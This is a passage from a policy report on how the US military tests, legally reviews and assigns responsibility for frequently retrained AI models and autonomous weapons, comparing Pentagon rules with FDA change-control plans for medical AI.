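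Much of what governs a changed model, including the 2024 test manual and the retesting clauses of Directive 3000.09, is departmental rules rather than statute, so the Board could apparently waive it. The under secretary also helps to set test policy and must approve autonomous weapons before formal development. The same office can therefore require a test or exempt a project from it.

As of early December 2026, no use of the waiver power appears to be public. The Board may have waived very little, or it may have granted waivers privately, since the strategy does not require it to publish its decisions. Congress must be notified of waivers of the directive's senior review, but that requirement does not clearly cover a Board decision to skip a test.

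### What a new base model does to old test results

Hegseth also wants program managers to buy systems with open interfaces, so that they can replace components "at commercial velocity". A standard interface ensures that a new model receives the same inputs as the old one and returns answers in a format the other software can read, but the answers may still differ.

Suppose a headquarters uses a language model to sort intelligence reports by urgency. The system's developers wrote instructions to suit that model and set a confidence level below which a person must check its answer. If they replace the model, earlier tests of who can log in, which databases the system can reach and whether staff can switch it off remain largely valid, because those functions lie outside the model. The accuracy measurements and the evidence for the confidence level no longer apply. If the new model is more confident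 when wrong, people would check fewer of its mistakes.

Testers can reuse the old test cases, but a supplier that runs the model on its own computers receives every question they ask. Unless the contract stops the supplier from keeping those questions, the cases may no longer be independent test data after a few rounds of testing.

Comparing the two models need not take long. Testers run both on the same n field reports. If a is the number that only the new model gets wrong, and b the number that only the old one gets wrong, then

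new error rate = old error rate + (a − b)/n.

Cases that both models get wrong cancel out. Only reports on which the models disagree can count towards a or b, so people have to check only those. For example, the models might disagree on 400 of 5,000 reports, with the new model alone wrong on 180, the old one alone wrong on 200, and both wrong in different ways on 20. If the old model's error rate on this kind of report was 6 per cent, the new model's is 5.6 per cent. The reviewers also have a list of the 180 regressions. At five minutes a report, checking all 400 takes one analyst about four working days.

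Thirty days is therefore enough for a useful comparison of this kind, but rare errors are harder to rule out. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand takes 2,995 failure-free trials, or about 100 a day for a month. A computer can run that many stored cases in an hour, but someone must first establish the right answer to each, and no unit could hold 100 realistic exercises a day.

The comparison is also harder when a model writes plans instead of choosing a category. Two models will rarely produce the same text, so people have to judge which differences matter. Small differences add up when agents take many steps. If two models would choose differently at 2 per cent of steps, and these differences were independent, their actions would diverge in about 18 per cent of ten-step tasks (1 − 0.98^10).

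No standard procedure requires any of these checks, because the 2024 manual leaves out generative AI. The strategy also does not require suppliers to keep the previous model available. A headquarters that discovers a serious regression in the sixth week can roll back only if the old model is still available, so the contract needs to guarantee that it is.

### Whether delay or haste is the greater risk

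Hegseth argues that military AI is a race in which commercial models improve so quickly that forces cannot rely on versions that are months old. He wants operators to try new systems, report back within days and receive updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". He concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". "Alignment" here could mean either agreement among Pentagon offices or the match between a model's behaviour and what its users intend. If he meant the second, he was accepting more of the failures that testing is supposed to prevent.

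He had already made a similar argument about weapons in general. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, in Defense News, quotes him as saying in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". This makes sense if the acquisition risk is that some money will go to projects that fail. But skipping a test can leave a fault undetected, and that fault is an operational risk for the troops who use the system.

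Delaying a software update can kill. The Patriot correction that reached Dhahran a day late fixed a known fault that had disabled the battery. But a new commercial model often replaces one that works, and in that case the military forgoes only the new model's improvement over the old one while it waits.

Supporters of the 30-day rule would have to show that each new model performs better on military tasks than the one it replaces, and that the benefit of having it a few weeks sooner outweighs the harm from faults that longer testing would have caught. The public evidence is much weaker than that. Fortune (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for the Board, describing how AI could take five hours to draft a report to Congress that would otherwise take staff 200 hours. This is a good reason to use AI for paperwork, but it does not compare a new model with last month's,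 and it leaves out the time needed to find mistakes in the draft.

Critics object to how the strategy treats oversight. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, an article on procurement law, argues that the strategy turns governance from a baseline into a "negotiable exception". Its main concern is that the Pentagon has gained the power to waive requirements while losing the experienced staff who could judge when a waiver is safe. ARI's *The New Iron Triangle* argues that the department has chosen speed and capability over reliability. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticises the strategy for giving no detailed guidance on complying with the laws of armed conflict.

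These objections are mainly to the text, and a power to waive rules is not harmful in itself. Large organisations accumulate requirements that no longer serve a purpose, and a board that recorded its reasons for waiving them would be better than quiet exceptions. To establish harm, the critics would have to show that the Board had waived tests that mattered, or that systems fielded under the strategy made more serious errors than those that went through the usual process. They have not shown either, but they could hardly do so while the Board's decisions remain private.

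Their argument about the balance of power is stronger. A project leader who wants to drop a test can take the matter to a monthly board, but the strategy creates no equivalent route for a tester who wants to delay a release. An office that refuses the CDAO's request for data has to justify the refusal within seven days, while nobody has to justify deploying a model without comparing it to the old one.

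How long to test also depends on what the model does. Suppose each day of delay costs a benefit g, the new model has a serious fault with probability p, testing would catch a share c of such faults, and an uncaught fault does harm h. Testing for t days is worthwhile when

g × t < p × c × h.

If a better drafting tool saves an extra 50 staff hours a day, a serious fault wastes 300 hours, p is 10 per cent and c is 80 per cent, testing is worthwhile only if it takes less than about half a day. If the same model instead helped to compile target lists, and a fault did a hundred times as much harm, up to 48 days of testing would be justified. Arguably the strategy's biggest weakness is that it sets the same 30-day target for both uses.

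### "Any lawful use" and a forced change of model

Suppliers usually publish policies that restrict how customers may use their models. Hegseth gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services. There is a reasonable democratic argument for this, since an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how its forces fight. But a use can be lawful and still be far outside a model's operating envelope. For example, the law may allow officers to use a model to translate intercepted messages in a language the model handles badly. A supplier that knew about the weakness could previously have prohibited that use, but under the new terms the government has to discover such limits itself.

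Anthropic resisted the change to its contract. Lawfare reports that Hegseth then announced he was designating the company a "supply chain risk", and that OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours later. According to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026), OpenAI accepted use for "any lawful purposes" but reportedly negotiated limits, including a ban on directing fully autonomous weapons and a requirement to run its models only in the cloud. The cloud requirement would keep the models off any drone that had to work without a communications link. The contract is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check its exact terms.

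The Pentagon also ordered a six-month phase-out of Anthropic's tools. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, could allow longer use "in rare and extraordinary circumstances" for activities critical to national security. Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026) reports that the dispute was still in court in October, when 17 former officials asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider a ruling.

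The phase-out meant replacing a base model because of a contractual dispute. Units that had built tools on Anthropic's models would lose much of their test evidence, even if the tools worked well. Armed forces therefore need to be able to compare models quickly, whether or not they want the newest one.

### The cut to the independent test office

DOT&E is the office best placed to demand such comparisons for weapons. Congress created it in 1983, and it reports to both the secretary and Congress. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut civilian staff and end its contractor support. He said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed weapons delivery, and he projected savings of $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

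The office had 126 authorised civilian posts, of which 106 were filled. The order left it with 30. By January 2026 the number had risen to 45, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Cyber assessment then had nine posts, one fewer than before the cut, while land warfare had five, down from 19. Defense News reports that the office also lost its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which would have been a natural place for work on AI.

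DOT&E also cut the number of programmes it oversees, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some of the removed programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. The workload still rose from about 2.1 programmes per authorised post to 3.8. These figures understate the increase, because contractors had previously done part of the work.

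GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Staff reported gaps in their expertise in electronic warfare, an area where DOT&E had earlier exposed the F-35 laboratory's shortage of test equipment. In an August letter to Hegseth published by Senator Warren's office (2026), members of Congress cite GAO's finding that staff also had no access for about two months to the central collection of test data, which a contractor managed.

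GAO identified a higher risk of undocumented faults but no confirmed case in which the cut let a faulty weapon reach troops. The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence of safety, because DOT&E is one of the main bodies that would find and document one. The public will also find such cases harder to notice because, according to the letter, the Pentagon had removed all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports from the office's website by 31 July 2026.

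The Board cannot waive a test that Congress has required by law, but DOT&E may be unable to oversee the test properly if it has too few staff. Many new systems also lack this protection. In February 2026, DOT&E oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 projects on a fast-track acquisition route that is outside its formal mandate. Its staff told GAO that the services could use such routes to avoid legally required operational testing.

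### Testing at the speed of software

Schmidt and Guertin, both former Pentagon officials, argue that fast delivery is compatible with independent testing. They propose automating regression tests and reusing developmental test results that testers have validated, both of which would suit frequent model changes.

The proposals still require staff. In the earlier example, checking the disagreements took one analyst about four days. If the department had 100 such applications and replaced the model in each six times a year, this work would occupy about 11 analysts full-time. That is few for the whole department, but it equals a quarter of DOT&E's remaining posts. Somebody would also have to keep the test cases current and secret.

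Official policy is moving slowly in the same direction. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) recommended updating the department's test policies to support faster delivery, partly by involving testers earlier. The Pentagon agreed with the first recommendation, to give testers a say in acquisition strategies, but GAO still listed it as open in March 2026. According to the August letter, the department had not addressed any of the 13 recommendations.

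Software rules now cover part of the problem. An instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires a person to review and approve any AI-written change to functions critical to safety or security (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). Developers remain accountable for the code, and projects must record which models and versions they used to generate or test it.

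These provisions mainly cover AI that writes software. When a headquarters replaces the model inside its report-sorting tool, there may be no AI-written code to review. A more general clause applies instead, under which each service or agency decides what risks its AI systems pose, verifies before deployment that they perform well enough, and monitors them afterwards. This means the organisation that wants the new model can also judge whether it is good enough.

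Separately, the Army's Project Gatekeeper, which went live on 23 October, speeds up security accreditation of suppliers' software and will soon use frontier AI models for security testing (Mitchell, 2026, *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*). The testing should help find ways an intruder could break in. It does not measure how often a model mistakes a civilian truck for a military one, so a commander should not treat accreditation as proof of safe behaviour.

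The Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI has too few staff to close the gap. By February 2026, it had filled only three of its ten posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

### New managers for drones

Hegseth has also concentrated authority over drones. According to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026), he created a portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems in mid-2026, who reports directly to the Pentagon's leadership. One manager could make sure every drone programme keeps its old models and records its regressions. But this manager is also responsible for delivering drones, so someone else should hold the independent test data and be able to object to a release.

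The Autonomous Warfare Command raises the same issue on a larger scale. Announcing it on 30 September, Hegseth said it would "fuse procurement with operations" and move decisions and money closer to front-line units (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A team called Project Agincourt is testing this model in the meantime, linking operators with entrepreneurs so they can adapt quickly. Each service will add its own component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

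Hegseth said he took the idea from Ukraine, whose great advantage, in his view, is a system built to adapt. Ukrainian units get fixes quickly, but their reports seldom reveal attacks on the wrong target. A command that copied only the link between soldiers and developers would have the same weakness.

The Pentagon has not publicly said who will test, approve or be able to stop the command's updates. The November planning memo obtained by Vincent sets dates for guidance to the services, new robotics careers, talks with Congress and the nomination of a commander by 7 January 2027, but the milestones she reports do not include a test organisation. The command's start-up money depends on a bill that may not pass, according to Myers (2026) in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*.

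Congress could settle these questions when it considers the command's authorities. For example, it could let DOT&E or another outside tester hold back an update until a senior official overrules the tester in writing. Congress may have little time, because the Pentagon plans to consult it by the end of December and, according to the memo, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if no legislation follows.

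## Legal review and responsibility after a weapon is retrained

The Pentagon can waive its own testing rules, but not the law of armed conflict. That law affects a retrained weapon at two points. A state may have to check that the changed weapon is lawful before fielding it. After a mistaken attack, investigators have to work out who is responsible. If the model changes every week, the version involved may have been in service for only a few days.

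### What Article 36 requires

The main rule on weapons reviews is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, or a new "means or method of warfare", must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The treaty binds more than 170 states, including Britain, Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Israel and India have not joined it, although the United States reviews new weapons under its own policy. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025), a paper from the Asser Institute, reports growing agreement that customary law also includes a basic duty to ensure that forces can use their weapons lawfully.

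Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a specific military target and limit its effects. They judge it by its normal expected use, since soldiers could misuse almost any weapon. They can also attach conditions, such as requiring units to keep a drone out of towns. Each state reviews its own weapons, and few reveal how.

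Article 36 sets a fairly low bar. It specifies no maximum error rate, so a drone that wrongly attacks one in every 100 civilian vehicles it detects might pass review, and so might a retrained version that attacks two in every 100. To reject the retrained version, a reviewer would have to argue that it had become indiscriminate or that it broke a condition of the first approval. Reviews can stop a weapon that nobody could use lawfully, but they will catch a decline after retraining only if the reviewers' conditions refer to measured performance.

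Lawyers also cannot judge a neural network by reading it. Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, argues that they should use test results as evidence. Testers would try a recognition model on thousands of ambiguous scenes, such as a convoy of the kind of pick-up truck that both civilians and fighters drive. Callahan works for Scale AI, a supplier that would benefit from more testing, but lawyers do need results this detailed, not just an average score.

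### Whether retraining creates a new weapon

Article 36 does not mention modifications, so states and lawyers disagree about when an existing weapon becomes a new one. On the narrowest reading that Kwik describes, a state reviews a weapon once, usually just before adopting it. A drone that passed in January would keep its approval through 40 retrainings. This approach is simple and probably close to what many states do, but it suits a rifle better than a model whose behaviour can change with each retraining.

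Belgium reopens a weapon's legal review when relevant new information appears, and Australia reviews modifications of existing weapons. Britain's stated policy is to review a weapon again after any change in its use or capability. The legal scholar William Boothby favours a new review when an upgrade changes a weapon's combat performance. Taken literally, the British policy and Boothby's test cover almost every retraining, because developers retrain a model to change what it can do.

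Researchers at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, took the strictest position in 2020. They warned that if a model keeps learning in use, the weapon's legal review could become invalid as soon as a unit used the weapon. Kwik thinks people often overstate this concern, because changing individual parameters does not fundamentally alter how an algorithm behaves.

That is true of a single parameter, but retraining changes many at once. It can also alter every parameter slightly and leave almost every answer the same. The number of changed parameters is therefore a poor legal test, and it makes more sense to ask whether the facts the reviewers relied on are still true. If they approved a drone partly because it recognised ambulances in tests, a version that no longer recognises them needs a new review, even if it makes fewer mistakes overall.

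Someone still has to notice that the facts have changed before a new review can begin. Kwik points out that software can change gradually and invisibly, so it is unclear when the duty to review arises. It is similarly unclear when a change triggers the Pentagon's requirement for a new senior review.

### Repeating the legal assessment

Kwik argues that even a broad rule on modifications would miss many failures, because sometimes the weapon stays the same and only people's knowledge of it changes. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, autonomous drones kill several civilians over a month because a pattern in traditional local clothing causes recognition errors when seen from one angle. Testers had considered regional clothing but not that angle. Several platoons see such errors, and each commander may take them for isolated accidents. Nobody has modified the drones, so most rules on modified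 weapons would not reopen the review.

Kwik's remedy is "iterative assessment", in which reviewers treat every legal approval as provisional, collect data after fielding and revise the approval when they learn something new. In this case they might ban the drones from regions where people wear such clothing. Kwik expects that to take longer than a month, so commanders have to act as well. They track harm to civilians, share reports with neighbouring units and superiors, and change how they use the weapon. A commander who knows only that the victims were local civilians could withhold the drone, or fly it only where surveillance has found no such civilians. Kwik thinks it would be unreasonable to check only for the distinctive clothing, because nobody in the field has confirmed that the clothing is the cause.

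Kwik presents sharing fault reports as best practice, not existing law, and accepts that it takes labour and equipment that forces may need elsewhere. Weekly retraining makes it harder. Kwik argues that commanders must respond to a fault in a colleague's drone if both drones run the same algorithm, but they can only know this if each report includes a version number. Warnings can also go out of date, because the next retraining may remove the fault or create a similar one that nobody has reported yet.

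The number of reviews is another problem. A force that retrained 40 recognition models every week would produce 2,080 versions a year. If each review took a lawyer one day, the force would need nine or ten lawyers, each working 220 days a year. If each review took a working week, it would need about 47. Engineers would have to explain the test results to all of these lawyers.

It is unclear whom the lawyers who review retrained weapons should work for. Additional Protocol I already requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders. An adviser at headquarters could answer within hours, but would be advising the commander who urgently wants the update. A central office would be more independent but slower. One workable arrangement would let the adviser suspend a version's approval on suspicion, but let only the central office restore it.

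### International promises and British rules

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, though it is not legally binding. Unusually for an international text, it deals directly with updating. Under the declaration, states should use "processes such as monitoring" to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded" in "self-learning or continuously updating" military AI. The wording resembles the retesting clause in Directive 3000.09 and has the same gaps. The reference to monitoring may weaken it further, because monitoring in the field detects a fault only after the new version is in use.

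British policy is more specific about who is responsible. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published in November 2024, directs defence organisations to appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers and to manage the risks of AI throughout a system's life. This is internal policy, not law, but an investigator looking into a British drone would at least know which senior officer to ask. That officer could not personally examine each week's model, so much would depend on whether they had assigned someone to do it.

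### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats have drafted a common rule on modified weapons but have not agreed to make it binding. They meet in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties.

Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, states should review any modification that has "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. This suits retraining well because it refers to behaviour, so it would cover a model that began to confuse ambulances with trucks even if engineers had rewritten no rules. Each state would still decide what counted as significant, so a series of small changes could escape review. Under the draft, states should also ensure that a weapon cannot significantly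 change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. Weekly retraining would not break that rule if engineers carried it out.

In the draft, states "should" review modifications but "must" have effective ways to investigate incidents that may have broken the law. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, asked the group in March for changes that would make the measures on review and testing legal requirements (*Box IV*, 2026). By contrast, the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that the United States declined to accept fixed thresholds that might constrain military operations.

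The chair made further changes in the last days of the talks. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial transcript, the chair preferred "material" to "substantially" throughout the text because "substantially" was unhelpfully ambiguous. "Material" seems unlikely to settle which retrainings count. The chair also reworded several paragraphs to allow for states' differing legal obligations.

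The group's report, adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026, describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". The international lawyer Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this could extend Article 36 reviews to sensors or analysis software that might supply data to an autonomous weapon. Retraining a system like Maven could then require a legal review, even though Maven does not fire weapons.

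The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supported the draft that went into the final session, including its requirements for realistic testing and traceable decisions. But the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) objects to the removal of an earlier provision that allowed autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be back in civilian use by the time a drone strikes it. The provision would also have made it harder for a developer to add ordinary pick-up trucks to a drone's targets through retraining.

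None of this will become binding soon. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report of the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026. The United States favoured voluntary norms. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) cites Stop Killer Robots' count of 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but the CCW works by consensus, so their support was not enough. The conference gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument and postponed the decision on whether it would be binding.

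### Who is responsible for a mistaken attack

People who commit war crimes are individually responsible for them, but most war crimes require intent, or at least awareness of a serious risk. Command responsibility extends criminal liability to superiors. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, military commanders are liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The drafters had human subordinates in mind. A drone cannot commit a crime, so command responsibility does not apply unless a person has committed one.

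A state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces, even when soldiers exceed their orders or no individual is found guilty. If those acts break international law, the state owes reparation. But an honest mistake may not break the law if the forces took every feasible precaution.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody can fairly be blamed for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does. In his view, programmers who disclosed a weapon's limits cannot be held responsible for what it later learns to do, commanders cannot be held responsible for choices their orders did not determine, and punishing a machine is pointless. Sparrow holds that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, and concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. An article in Responsible Statecraft makes a related argument about today's targeting software,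 that individual criminal responsibility loses its basis if commanders, lawyers and courts cannot know why a system chose a target.

Replying to Sparrow, Marcus Schulzke (2013) argued that developers, commanders and civilian leaders share responsibility because they set the limits within which the weapon acts. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) argued that society can accept some deaths for which nobody is to blame, provided that those in charge have set a tolerable failure rate and the weapon does not exceed it. Rebecca Crootof (2016) proposed "war torts", under which states would pay for serious violations by autonomous weapons even if nobody had acted wilfully.

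Sparrow's argument is strongest for a weapon that learns on its own, because when people retrain a weapon, somebody has chosen the data, run the tests and approved the result. But the replies by Schulzke and by Simpson and Müller work in practice only if somebody set a limit and investigators can find out who did.

### A drone retrained on Monday strikes an ambulance on Friday

Suppose a drone chooses its own targets on a stretch of road that a commander has approved. On Monday the developer retrains the drone's recognition model to find army trucks with white covers, and version 15 replaces version 14. On Friday a drone running version 15 hits an ambulance and kills four people.

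| Person | What they knew before the strike | Records an investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Annotators had disagreed about 60 blurred images of white vehicles, and the supplier labelled them all as army trucks | The images, the conflicting labels and the name of whoever chose between them |
| Developer | Average accuracy had risen from 90 to 92 per cent; nobody had mentioned the disputed labels | Training data and settings, and working copies of both versions |
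| Tester | False alarms had risen from 13 to 14 per 1,000 civilian vehicles, against a limit of 20; one was an ambulance that version 14 had recognised | Results for each image, for both versions |
| Approver | A one-page summary put false alarms within the limit | The summary, the signed approval and the reasons for it |
| Commander | Version 15 found more trucks; nobody had passed on that a neighbouring unit had aborted an attack on an ambulance on Thursday | The update notice, Thursday's report and a list of who received it |
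| Operator | The boundary and time limit were correct; jamming cut the video before the drone chose its target | Mission settings, the version on board and the drone's last images |

Nobody intended to attack an ambulance or knew enough to expect it. Together, though, the people involved had two clear warnings, the tester's image and Thursday's near miss. The test set contained only 12 ambulances, and the system failed on one of them. At 95 per cent confidence, that result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 34 per cent, but nobody could see this from the total of 14 false alarms.

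The Geneva Conventions protect ambulances, and deliberately attacking one is a war crime. Here a prosecutor could at most allege recklessness, which the UN's investigators found in the Minab school strike. Recklessness requires somebody to have been aware of the risk, and Kwik observes that a risk decision-makers could have discovered but did not know about cannot establish a guilty mind. Command responsibility does not apply either, because no subordinate committed a crime. The outcome might be different if Thursday's report had reached the commander, because sending out version 15 again on Friday without extra precautions would have been unreasonable, and perhaps reckless.

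The case against the state is stronger. Its forces had to do everything feasible to verify that the target was military. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* explains that this duty applies to the particular object under attack. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not show that the object a sensor has detected is a launcher. Sari (2026) concludes that nobody can complete this verification when activating an autonomous weapon. The remaining verification depends partly on the model, so retraining that makes the model worse at recognising ambulances also makes the force worse at verifying targets.

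Passing on Thursday's report would have taken minutes, which suggests that the force did not do everything feasible. The state could reply that the law judges decision-makers on the information they had, and that neither the commander nor the operator had this information. A court would have to decide whether to count what the force as a whole knew. The victims' families might never get the case to court, because states are generally immune from lawsuits in other countries' courts.

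If the supplier and developer are private companies, their mistakes fall mainly under contract and civil law. A company that sold its model for "any lawful use" could also argue that it did not decide where the drone flew.

Some of these gaps would remain even if every record had survived. A war crime would still require a guilty mind, the law would still set no limit on the error rate, and the families might still have no court to hear their case. Only governments can close these gaps, by changing the law.

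With complete records, the investigator could run versions 14 and 15 on the drone's last images. If version 14 also classified the ambulance as a truck, Monday's retraining did not cause the strike. If only version 15 did, the error was a regression, and the developer could retrain several times without the 60 disputed images to see whether the fault disappeared. These tests don't require anyone to explain the network's inner workings, which partly answers the argument in Responsible Statecraft. But if the developer has deleted version 14, or nobody recorded which version was on board, the investigator cannot tell whether the retraining contributed to the strike.

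When the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them. Data recorded by the ship's Aegis combat system showed that it was climbing. Kwik suggests that military AI should similarly log all its inputs and outputs. An attack drone usually destroys its log on impact, so it would have to transmit its last images beforehand, which jamming may prevent. The crew could at least write down the drone's version number before take-off.

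The remaining gaps come from missing duties. The supplier did not have to disclose disputed labels, the tester did not have to report a single new error on an ambulance, and nobody had to tell other units about Thursday's near miss. The force could have assigned each of these duties to a named person without changing international law, and then disciplined anyone who neglected them. Without such duties, blame tends to fall on the people nearest the launch, as it did on the tactical director after Patriot shot down the F/A-18.

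## Approving changes in advance and limiting the system from outside the model

A force that retrains 40 models every week cannot give each version a full review. It can instead approve a class of changes once, as American medical regulators have tried. It can also restrict what a system can do regardless of its model's output, as engineers have tried on a US Air Force test aircraft.

### One approval for several medical updates

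The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including AI that reads scans or monitors patients. A manufacturer normally has to apply again if it changes a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety. In December 2022 Congress created an exception, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device and, once the FDA has authorised both, can make the planned changes without another application.

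FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan have three parts. The first is a description of each planned change, such as retraining on scans from a new make of scanner. The second is a protocol for how the manufacturer will collect data and retrain, test and release the model, with pass marks set in advance. The third is an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. The current edition, from August 2025, keeps this structure.

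Two of FDA's recommendations would fill gaps in the Pentagon's retesting rules. FDA wants manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original device and the version before it, which would reveal a series of small declines in performance. If a version fails its tests and the manufacturer cannot resolve the problem, FDA recommends recording the failure and not releasing that version. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan generally breaks the law, and FDA can seek an injunction or seizure of the device.

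A plan must also keep the device within its intended use. FDA describes hypothetical software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the software still detects nearly as many real emergencies. The retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new authorisation to offer that as a feature, because nobody has agreed how to test it. Similarly, a drone model retrained on striped trucks might start to recognise fuel tankers. A hospital can ignore an unapproved prediction, but an autonomous drone might act on one, so its developer would have to disable the new target type before release.

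The manufacturer of Fibresolve, which analyses chest scans for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has published the results of an update made under such a plan. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) ran versions 1 and 2 on data from the same 300 patients, which the developer had kept out of training. Version 2 detected 44.6 per cent of cases, up from 41.0, and correctly cleared 88.0 per cent of the other patients, up from 86.6. The plan required version 2 to meet the original device's accuracy targets and allowed neither figure to fall by more than 10 percentage points.

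The two versions disagreed on 10 patients. Since version 2 was right about 228 patients and version 1 about 222, the update must have corrected eight errors and introduced two. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11 per cent of the time, so the improvement is uncertain. Some of the authors are also affiliated with the developer. But the trial did show that the update had done no serious harm, which was the purpose of the plan. The developer also kept version 1 for patients who lacked the extra measurements that version 2 needs.

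Few manufacturers have used these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found them for only 43 of the 794 AI devices (5.4 per cent) that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. For 72 per cent of the plans, public documents covered all four elements the researchers looked for, including how users would learn of changes. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, quotes their conclusion that "unidentified barriers" remain. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices (16.7 per cent) authorised in 2024. The two studies evidently counted different sets of devices.

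Most medical AI therefore changes much less often than a Ukrainian drone model. *AEGIS*, a paper on governing medical AI after release, notes that manufacturers generally lock their models once a regulator has authorised them. It adds that the FDA's adverse event database cannot capture gradual decline in a model's performance, because such decline is not a reportable event. The American experience shows that a regulator can approve changes in advance, but the method has not yet been tested at anything like a weekly pace.

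### A change plan for a drone

Suppose officials approve a drone to attack three types of army truck on open roads by day. As in the earlier example of ten retrainings, the approved model wrongly flags 10 of every 1,000 civilian vehicles. A short plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | What the developer promises | How an enemy breaks the analogy with medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Retraining to recognise the same three trucks under new nets, paint or mud | It can invent a disguise that nobody listed |
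| Changes that need new approval | New target types, places, light or weather, and any change to the abort command or boundary | It can drive at night or through villages, where the plan does not apply |
| Data | Footage from several units, labelled by two people, with no unit's footage in both the training and test sets | It can stage scenes for the cameras |
| Tests | The new, previous and originally approved versions all run on 5,000 withheld images of civilian vehicles and 2,000 of army trucks | It can make the truck images out of date by repainting |
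| Pass marks | No more than 15 false alarms per 1,000 civilian vehicles, and no more on ambulances than the approved version | It can make its trucks look like whatever the model has learned to spare |
| Release and rollback | Crews receive a note on what changed, and two earlier versions stay ready for use | It may already know how to defeat the earlier versions |

Under this plan, the developer could have released the first two of the ten retrainings, for nets and striped paint, without asking anyone. The third, for dusk, would have gone back to the officials, who would have reviewed the drone again long before it was attacking pick-up trucks in villages.

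The Fibresolve researchers could reuse scans from 2005 to 2018 because a lung disease does not change its appearance to avoid detection. Drone testers need new images after every new disguise, and collecting them takes time that the plan was supposed to save. Images of civilian vehicles go out of date more slowly, so the part of the test that protects civilians should stay valid longer than the part that measures hits. The FDA recommends publishing a summary of planned changes, but an enemy who had such a summary for a drone would know which disguises the developer expected.

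Most of the work comes before the first update. The developer has to assess each change and how the changes affect one another, and five kinds of change can occur in 31 combinations. FDA therefore recommends including only a limited number of specific changes.

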